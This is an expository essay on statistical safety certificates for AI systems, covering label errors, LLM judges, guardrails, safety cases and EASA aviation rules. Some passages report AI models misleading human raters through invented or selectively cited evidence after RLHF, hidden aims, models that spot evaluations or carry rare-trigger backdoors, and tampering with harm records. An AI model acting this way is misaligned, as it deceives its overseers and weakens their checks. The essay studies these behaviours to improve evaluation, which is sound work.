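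That conclusion depends on which fifth of the harmful conversations the judge catches. If it had a 20% chance of catching each one, flagging none of 3,000 conversations would limit the harm rate to 0.5%. But if it always catches one pattern of harm in five and never the other four, the same result gives no limit for those four. Only human labels can distinguish the two cases.

### Errors in standard labels

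Label errors are common even in data that researchers treat as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each one, or each of a random sample in the largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

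By this count, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The share ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of drawings, and was 6% for the ImageNet validation set. These are lower limits because the workers didn't review labels that the algorithm had passed. The researchers also found some mistaken corrections on which all five workers agreed.

Most of the errors were systematic. A tiger, for instance, is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player". On images with wrong labels, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often, because they had learned some of the labelers' error patterns. This would count as better performance in a certificate computed from the original labels.

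Wrong labels also affect conformal prediction, because its guarantee covers the label that the labeler would give. Suppose a hospital wants its sets of diagnoses to contain the right one for 90% of patients, and 5% of its calibration labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are random diagnoses that the sets never contain, the method has to cover about 94.7% of the correct labels to reach 90% overall. The sets are then larger than necessary, but they still meet the hospital's target. If the model makes the same mistakes as the labelers, its sets may contain all of the wrong labels, and as few as 85% of patients may get a set with the right diagnosis.

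### Language models as labelers

Language-model judges are cheap enough to label millions of conversations, but they have consistent biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists several that earlier studies found: judges favor their own answers, longer answers and answers that contain lists, and the order of two answers can change the verdict. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), studies have found errors in the same directions across families of models. A panel of judges from different companies may therefore make many of the same errors.

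Developers often justify a judge by how often it agrees with human experts. This can be very misleading when failures are rare, because even a judge that never flags anything agrees with the experts almost all the time. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a judge that agrees with the experts on a share $a$ of cases can still overstate or understate a model's score by as much as $1-a$. To be sure of ranking two models whose true scores differ by two percentage points, a developer who knows nothing else about the judge would need over 99% agreement for each model.

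They also show how a fairly accurate judge can get a ranking wrong. When a new model answers a question correctly and the judge has the wrong answer, the judge marks it down. If several models answer correctly whenever the judge does, and there are only two possible answers, the best model gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, they used Llama-3-70B to score the ten best models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The judge was right on 79% of the questions, but its ranking differed greatly from the true one.

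Labels attributed to experts can come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in one of its tests. A model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39, so most of the test measures agreement between two models.

### Combining a judge with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and coauthors introduced in 2023, uses expert labels to correct a judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. A judge labels a large sample, and experts label a small random sample that the judge labels too. The estimate is

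$$\hat r=\underbrace{\text{judge's rate}}_{\text{large sample}}+\underbrace{\text{experts' rate}-\text{judge's rate}}_{\text{shared cases}}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 2% of 100,000 conversations. In 2,000 conversations that the experts also label, the judge flags 42 (2.1%) and the experts flag 12 (0.6%). The estimated harm rate is $2.0\%+0.6\%-2.1\%=0.5\%$.

This estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided the shared cases come from the same distribution as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when they don't. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and a model is right half the time. If only a quarter of the answers in the shared cases were correct, prediction-powered inference would estimate the model's accuracy at 40%, while the correction based on sensitivity and specificity would still give 50%.

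That correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which fails if the kinds of harm change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that developers can in principle reuse one set of expert labels to correct a judge's scores for several models, but only under this assumption. An operator who has just released a new version of an assistant has reason to doubt the assumption, since the new version may fail in new ways.

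**How many expert labels a judge can save.** Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, $n$ expert labels are worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without the judge. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is right 90% of the time for both correct and incorrect answers. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.39, so 610 expert labels with the judge are worth at most about 1,000 without it.

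Their main theorem applies when a judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the expert labels. In tests on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, the possible saving stayed below this limit except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The saving rose when one judge reported probabilities instead of verdicts, but it exceeded one half only for weaker models.

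A sufficiently accurate judge can avoid the theorem's limit. For example, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the evaluated model could multiply the value of each expert label by up to 20. Such a judge is plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized judge.

The medical assistant is a hard case. If 99.9% of its conversations are harmless, a judge has to agree with the experts on more than 99.9% of conversations to escape the limit. Lee and colleagues ask when expert labels are better used to measure a judge than to estimate the failure rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% for measuring the judge to be the better use, even when half of all cases are failures. When the failure rate is 0.1%, their formula requires both to be about 99.9%, which is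 similar to the agreement required above.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat using the expert labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to the required accuracy. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

A judge saves little expert review when harm is rare, because the total harm rate includes harmful conversations that the judge clears. To show with 95% confidence that these make up at most 0.1% of traffic, experts have to examine about 3,000 random conversations that the judge cleared and find no harm. They could have certified the assistant without the judge by reviewing the same number. The operator can avoid this review only by assuming that harmful conversations collected elsewhere resemble those in her traffic and using them to measure the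 judge's sensitivity.

**Labels with a limit on their errors.** *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a procedure that uses a model to label part of a dataset while keeping the share of wrong labels within a chosen limit. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model labels every case and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the cases.
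3. For each possible uncertainty threshold, the procedure uses this sample to calculate an upper limit on the errors that the model's labels below the threshold would add to the dataset.
4. The model's labels stand up to the point where this limit exceeds the permitted error rate, and experts label everything more uncertain.

With high probability over the procedure's random sampling, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is within the limit. The table gives results for a limit of 5% with 95% confidence.

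| Labeling task | Model | Errors if the model labels everything | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 38% | 14% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | GPT-4o | 25% | 28% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 19% | 18% |
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | ResNet-152 | 22% | 60% |

The number of expert labels saved depends on whether the uncertainty scores identify the likely errors. GPT-4o had a lower error rate on misinformation than ResNet-152 had on ImageNet, but it saved far fewer expert labels because its stated confidence predicted its errors less well. For political bias, Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to re-estimate the uncertainty. This saved 42% of the expert labels, compared with 14% and 8% for the two models separately.

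A 5% limit on wrong labels may be acceptable for a study of newspapers, but it is far too loose for the medical assistant's certificate. In a sample of 3,000 conversations, it would allow 150 harmful ones to go undetected, but the certificate depends on there being none. The method also treats the experts' labels as correct, so any errors the experts share remain in the finished dataset.

### Errors that training can learn

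Developers often train and test a model on the same kind of judgments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this makes systematic errors in those judgments especially dangerous. Human raters, he writes, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns to predict their ratings accurately also learns their errors. A system that then maximizes its ratings will seek out the cases in which raters wrongly approve. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

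A much weaker form of the argument is enough to undermine a certificate. Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations are harmful before training, and reviewers always recognize 80% of this harm and never recognize the rest. If training removes 99% of the harm they recognize and none of the rest, the true harm rate falls from 1% to 0.208%, while the flagged rate falls from 0.8% to 0.008%. The assistant is safer, but the reviewers' sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 4%. An operator who still assumes 80% sensitivity will estimate a harm rate of 0.01%, about a twentieth of the true rate.

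In this example, training only has to remove the failures the reviewers notice, and the model doesn't have to seek out their mistakes. If the reviewers instead had an independent 20% chance of missing each harmful conversation, training could reduce every kind of harm and their sensitivity would stay at 80%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder for human raters to detect. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward designed to imitate human approval. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs.

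The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The correct answers came from panels of people without time limits and, for the programs, from a full set of tests. For the passages, the researchers tried one reward based on general chatbot preferences and another on judgments of this task.

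| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | up 18 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. When answering questions about passages, the models had learned to invent or selectively cite evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programs they wrote became harder to read and had fewer of the errors that raters usually look for.

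The raters' sensitivity to wrong answers fell from 59% to 35% after training with the task-specific reward. A developer who measured sensitivity before training and reused that figure in the correction afterward would underestimate the share of wrong answers by a factor of about 1.7, even before accounting for false alarms.

The experiment used small models, with about seven billion parameters, and the raters' short time limits made mistakes likely. The reward for programs was crude, since a program needed to pass only its two simplest tests. The researchers chose it because the raters relied on a few simple tests, and because it predicted their verdicts almost as well as one rater's verdicts predicted another's. The results are good evidence that training can teach models to exploit hurried raters, but they don't show how large the effect would be with experts who have time and good tools.

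**What more labels can't fix.** Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, gives a theoretical version of the problem by treating human feedback as a channel that carries a limited amount of information. Suppose people want one of $M$ equally likely things, and their feedback carries at most $C$ bits of information about which one. If any wrong choice counts as a full error, the learner's error rate is at least

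$$1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 possibilities and four bits of information, a learner is wrong at least half the time. Extra labels don't help if they carry no new information about what people want. Cao argues that a powerful learner may then keep improving its score by fitting quirks of the feedback. But the theorem takes $C$ as fixed. If better feedback carries eight bits, the lower limit on the error rate falls to 10%.

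The possibility of better feedback is also the main reply to Yudkowsky's argument. If raters' errors are regular, other people can find and describe them. An audit might reveal that reviewers always miss one drug interaction, and the operator could then add it to their checklist. A panel that includes a pharmacist can recognize harms that a general reviewer misses, and a model can help by looking up every dose and flagging suspicious passages. Wen and colleagues could detect the raters' errors only because they had answers from people with more time and from more thorough tests.

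An audit has to include conversations that the reviewers cleared, since checking only flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses. It also has to come after the last round of training, because training may have changed which errors remain. If the operator then trains the assistant on the auditors' verdicts, the assistant may learn the auditors' errors too, so she needs other evidence for the next certificate.

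Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with systems much more capable than their evaluators. He argues that people can't tell from such a system's outputs whether the consequences will be good. Better evaluation is a strong reply when the error is a wrong dose, which a pharmacist can recognize and a patient's blood test may confirm. It is a much weaker reply when no available expert or test can detect a plan's harm, because an audit would miss the same harm that the original labels missed.

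## From a certificate to a claim of safety

The medical assistant's operator can state with 95% confidence that her labeler would flag at most 0.1% of its conversations as harmful. She wants to conclude that the assistant is safe to release, which takes five premises:

1. The loss counts the harm that matters. A test for dangerous advice doesn't cover leaked health records.
2. The labeler recognizes that harm when it occurs.
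3. Conversations after release come from the distribution she sampled.
4. The failures that the limit allows are tolerable, both in number and in severity.
5. Her sample wasn't one of the unlucky ones, at most 5% of all samples, that produce a false bound.

The confidence parameter $\delta$ concerns only the last premise. Suppose the operator gives each of the five premises a 95% probability. The probability that all five are true could then be as low as 75%, because the five chances of error can add up to 25%. Even if she removed all doubt about the sample, this minimum would rise only to 80%. If any premise is false, the certificate no longer supports the conclusion, though the assistant may still be safe.

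### Three claims about a model

A certificate can support the claim "this filter misses under 1% of harmful outputs on this traffic", which specifies an event, a rate and a distribution. If the filter catches all of about 300 harmful outputs sampled at random from that traffic, and the labels are right, the claim has 95% confidence. Making the claim doesn't require deciding whether a 1% miss rate is tolerable, and the claim doesn't cover next year's traffic.

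Sampling alone can't support the claim "the model will commit no catastrophic act in a year of use", because the tester would need far more test cases without a catastrophic act than the year will have uses. The year will also bring situations that nobody can sample yet. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect the use of powerful AI to create some of these situations.

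The third claim, "the model has no hidden aim", is about the model's goals rather than a rate. A model might have a goal its developers didn't intend and never act on it in the sample, perhaps because no good opportunity came up. Another might give harmful advice in 5% of conversations out of ignorance. Even a tester who knew both failure rates exactly couldn't infer from them which model had the hidden aim.

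She can test a narrower claim instead. If she gives the model 3,000 random opportunities to copy a password it doesn't need, and it never does, she can be 95% confident that it would do so in at most 0.1% of such situations. This bound covers only that behavior in that kind of setup. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial evaluations from real use, so a model's behavior in a test may not represent its behavior in use.

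### Two models that random tests can't separate

Even a very large test can fail to separate two assistants like the earlier pair, which differed on only one question. Suppose the inputs on which they differ make up one in a billion draws from the reference distribution, and on those inputs the second assistant does something catastrophic. The probability that a million random tests include none of them is

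$$(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx0.999.$$

When that happens, the tester has the same evidence about both assistants.

The certificates for both assistants can be true. A million clean tests support a limit of about three failures per million, and the second assistant is within that limit because it fails once in a billion messages. But the tests can't establish that it never fails. At 2.5 billion messages a day, at least one dangerous input would arrive on 92% of days. An attacker who knew one could send it deliberately, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

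This argument applies to testers who draw inputs at random and look only at the outputs. A tester who chooses suspicious inputs or examines the model's internal activations may find the difference. The argument also doesn't show how likely training would be to produce the second assistant.

Barzdukas and colleagues show that training can at least produce a model whose behavior depends on the source of the question. They gave multiple-choice questions one of two labels, A or B, and fine-tuned a small model to imitate two characters. One character answered the A questions and refused the B questions, and the other did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the questions under both labels were identical.

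A certificate computed from the A questions would have been valid but would have guaranteed nothing about the B questions. The researchers built the two characters into the model on purpose, so the experiment shows that such models are possible, not that ordinary training produces them.

### When no single failure matters

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) that average performance is enough in some settings. He calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

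How reassuring a test result is depends on the largest cost that one conversation could cause, $M$. If 3,000 random conversations cause no cost at all, the operator can be 95% confident that the average cost is at most 0.1% of $M$. That limit is 5 cents per conversation if the worst outcome is a $50 refund, but $10 million per conversation if the worst outcome is a $10 billion disaster, which is too high to reassure the operator.

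Retraining also makes the third premise less important. Suppose the medical assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and formats 2% of its replies badly. A change in traffic raises this to 10%, and the developer takes a week to notice and retrain. The delay causes about 56,000 extra badly formatted replies. These are a nuisance but do no lasting damage, whereas the same delay would be unacceptable if the replies recommended overdoses.

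Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the developer can recognize the failures, since retraining can't correct harm that no labeler notices. The damage done before retraining also has to be small or reversible.

Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how a model might keep failing on new tasks despite repeated retraining. They built a model that responded to the year marked on each task. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 fixed its performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2027. In a low-stakes setting, a model like this would perform poorly for a period every year. If its first failure in 2026 were catastrophic, retraining would come too late to prevent the harm.

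The same assistant can be low-stakes in one respect and high-stakes in another. An operator can sometimes lower the stakes without changing the model, for instance by having a pharmacist check every dose before a patient receives the drug.

### Guarantees based on a model of the world

For high-stakes systems, Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that don't depend on test cases alone. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

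Their simplest example of a quantitative safety claim still comes from testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles, with about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles. The conclusion could stop being true if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

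The approach they propose, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Such a guarantee can cover every input, because the verifier uses a description of the world instead of a sample. It can also cover the consequences of a reply. An automatic dose check needs only the reply, but proving that the reply won't injure the patient requires a model of what the patient will do with it and how the drug will act.

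#### Objections to the approach

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. And every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

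The first reply is persuasive, because a cautious model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It could allow for the patient taking any amount from nothing to twice the recommended dose, and the verifier would check that every amount in that range is safe. The second reply is weaker, because a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while a dangerous plan needs only one reliable route to its goal. The third is true, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

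A calculation in their paper shows how much accuracy the world model needs. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The probability that the system really stays safe is then at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With an $\epsilon$ of one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. To reach 95%, $\epsilon$ has to be about one in 20,000, and showing that would take roughly 58,000 independent checks of the world model without an error. To limit the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million, $\epsilon$ has to be one in a billion. Unless the world model has other support, such as well-tested physics, we still have to measure very rare failures, now in the world model.

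Writing the specification may be just as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust definition would require a very detailed world model. As they hope, better theorem-proving software would help the verifier, but it wouldn't correct a poor specification.

Narrow specifications are much easier, and engineers already use them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the use of Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, on early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Reluplex proved ten properties of how the networks avoid other aircraft, each about a network's outputs for stated ranges of inputs. Nobody has a comparable proof about everything a general-purpose assistant might cause.

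### A limit on harm in each context

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work on the verifier. They propose putting an upper bound on the probability of harm from each action just before the system takes it, instead of certifying an average in advance. A guardrail would block the action if the bound was too high.

The guardrail starts with a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, which is updated by Bayes's rule as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability that a given action will cause harm. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which, so the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

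Suppose the medical assistant has drafted a reply, and there are three theories about it.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability that the reply causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is healthy | 70% | 0.1% |
| The patient has mild kidney disease | 25% | 2% |
| The patient has severe kidney disease | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is 3.6%, which would be far too low if the patient had severe kidney disease. The proposed guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.1$, it drops the third theory and sets the limit at 2%, which is less cautious than the average. With $\alpha=0.01$, it keeps all three and sets the limit at 60%.

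Bengio and colleagues prove that the limit is valid with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every context and at every time, if

$$\alpha<\delta\times P(\text{true theory}),$$

where $P$ is the prior probability, before any data. If severe kidney disease had a prior probability of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, then $\alpha$ has to be below 0.5% to cover that case. The data don't have to be independent draws, and their distribution may change over time. For independent data, the paper gives a simpler rule that holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

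The guarantee for every context assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero, so it does not contradict the proofs that no useful guarantee of this kind exists without assumptions.

The pair of indistinguishable assistants shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the list includes, for each of a million untested inputs, a theory that the assistant is safe except on that input. These theories start with equal probability, and tests on other inputs don't change their relative probabilities. If $\alpha$ is small enough to cover the case in which one of them is true, the guardrail keeps all of them and blocks the assistant on all million inputs. If the developer leaves these theories off the list, the assistant can answer, but the guarantee no longer covers a rare trigger.

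The researchers tested the guardrail in a simple game with ten actions. Higher rewards were better up to a threshold, but any reward above it caused an explosion that ended the game. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee required an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

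The game also shows the limits of judging actions one at a time. One guardrail used the true probability of an explosion and blocked any action with a risk above 10%. Explosions were still common, because a 10% risk repeated over 25 actions gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues also consider a system that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might predict actual harm and another only recorded harm. They make the same predictions while the record is accurate, so no amount of accurate data favors the true one. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories under consideration. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, a protection that an ordinary certificate does not provide.

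The method is still far from practical use. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to calculate the probabilities efficiently, define harm in ordinary language and avoid excessive caution. They also ask how to ensure that the system proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

### Certificates in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues think that high confidence in a system requires a safety case, and that the case may combine tests with theory. A certificate can be the evidence for one step of the argument.

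For the medical assistant, the certificate would support an upper bound on flagged conversations in March. An audit of conversations that the labeler cleared would support the accuracy of the labels. Monitoring for new topics would support the assumption that April resembles March, and a verified dose check would limit the worst errors. The remaining errors would be less severe if the assistant couldn't order drugs itself. The operator would still have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a judgment about values as well as evidence.

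*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine several guarantees for an agent. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three patients. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules. The second checks whether the robot may act in its current situation, and blocks a visit if the room is closed for a medical procedure. The third controls the robot's movements as it carries out the plan.

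They argue that no single guardrail can do all three jobs, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Each later layer's guarantee assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds. If each guarantee holds with probability at least 99.9%, all three hold together with probability at least 99.7%, even if their failures are related. But if each 99.9% figure comes from its own certificate with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three figures are correct may be only 85%.

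The calculation also requires that the layers' failure rates stay the same in use. Bensalem and colleagues list changes after deployment as an open problem, along with calculating bounds from records that aren't independent.

### What the European aviation agency asks for

Aviation regulators have long required numerical evidence of safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this with AI regulation, which lacks verifiable risk thresholds. But the usual rules for aircraft software don't fit neural networks well, because they require engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the link between requirements and implementation in a trained network is statistical.

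The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. Their first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a visual landing guidance system as its example. The second ran until May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. They developed a process for training and verifying neural networks in which performance guarantees are used in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system.

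*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions for such guarantees. The inputs in use must fit the distribution that the developers identified from the system's requirements. The developers must also carefully control any evaluation of several models on the same test set, which can otherwise invalidate the guarantee.

**The objective on generalization.** Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Its objective LM-04 states that applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The paper gives the general form as

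$$\Pr\left[\,|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|<\varepsilon\,\right]>1-\delta,$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on the training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error in operation. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the gap between the two errors and not the failure rate itself. A network that is wrong 30% of the time both in training and in flight has no gap at all.

One of the paper's formulas calculates an upper bound on the gap from the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. For a VC dimension of one million, the bound is 55 percentage points with ten million training examples, and reducing it to one point takes about 124 billion. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

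For now, EASA suggests that applicants can use testing-phase bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity. The medical assistant's operator used this held-out approach, which requires a large separate test set. Under Objective LM-14, applicants should then verify their bounds on the test data.

EASA asks for evidence on the other premises too.

| Premise | Evidence that EASA asks for |
|---|---|
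| The loss counts the right harm | A loss function linked to the performance metrics, and test results linked to the metrics in the safety assessment |
| The labels are right | Checks for annotation errors and verification of the labels |
| Use resembles the test data | Test data that cover all the conditions for which the system is designed |
| The failures are tolerable | A safety assessment that uses the final test performance |
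| The sample was not unlucky | A generalization bound with a stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ |

Applicants also have to test the network in adverse conditions, on inputs outside its intended range and on inputs designed to make it fail, even if its average performance is good. If a test leads them to change the model or its data, they may need a new independent test set. EASA doesn't accept systems that continue to learn while in use, so an aircraft developer can't rely on learning in flight to correct failures.

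EASA commissioned a research project called MLEAP to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. In *MLEAP Final Report*, their May 2024 summary of the project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn that developers misunderstand generalization bounds. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalization, so a network with a better score may do worse on new data. The team also found no single method that could establish whether a dataset was complete and representative, and every method they tested required careful analysis by experts.

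Issue 2 is not definitive guidance, so LM-04 indicates what EASA expects but is not a legal requirement. EASA's terms of reference for the formal rules take Issue 2 as their basis. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the agency opened its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, to three months of public comment in November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

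In 2026, EASA also consulted on a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, still lists quantifiable generalization bounds among EASA's requirements. It argues that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish that a network is correct across a large input space.
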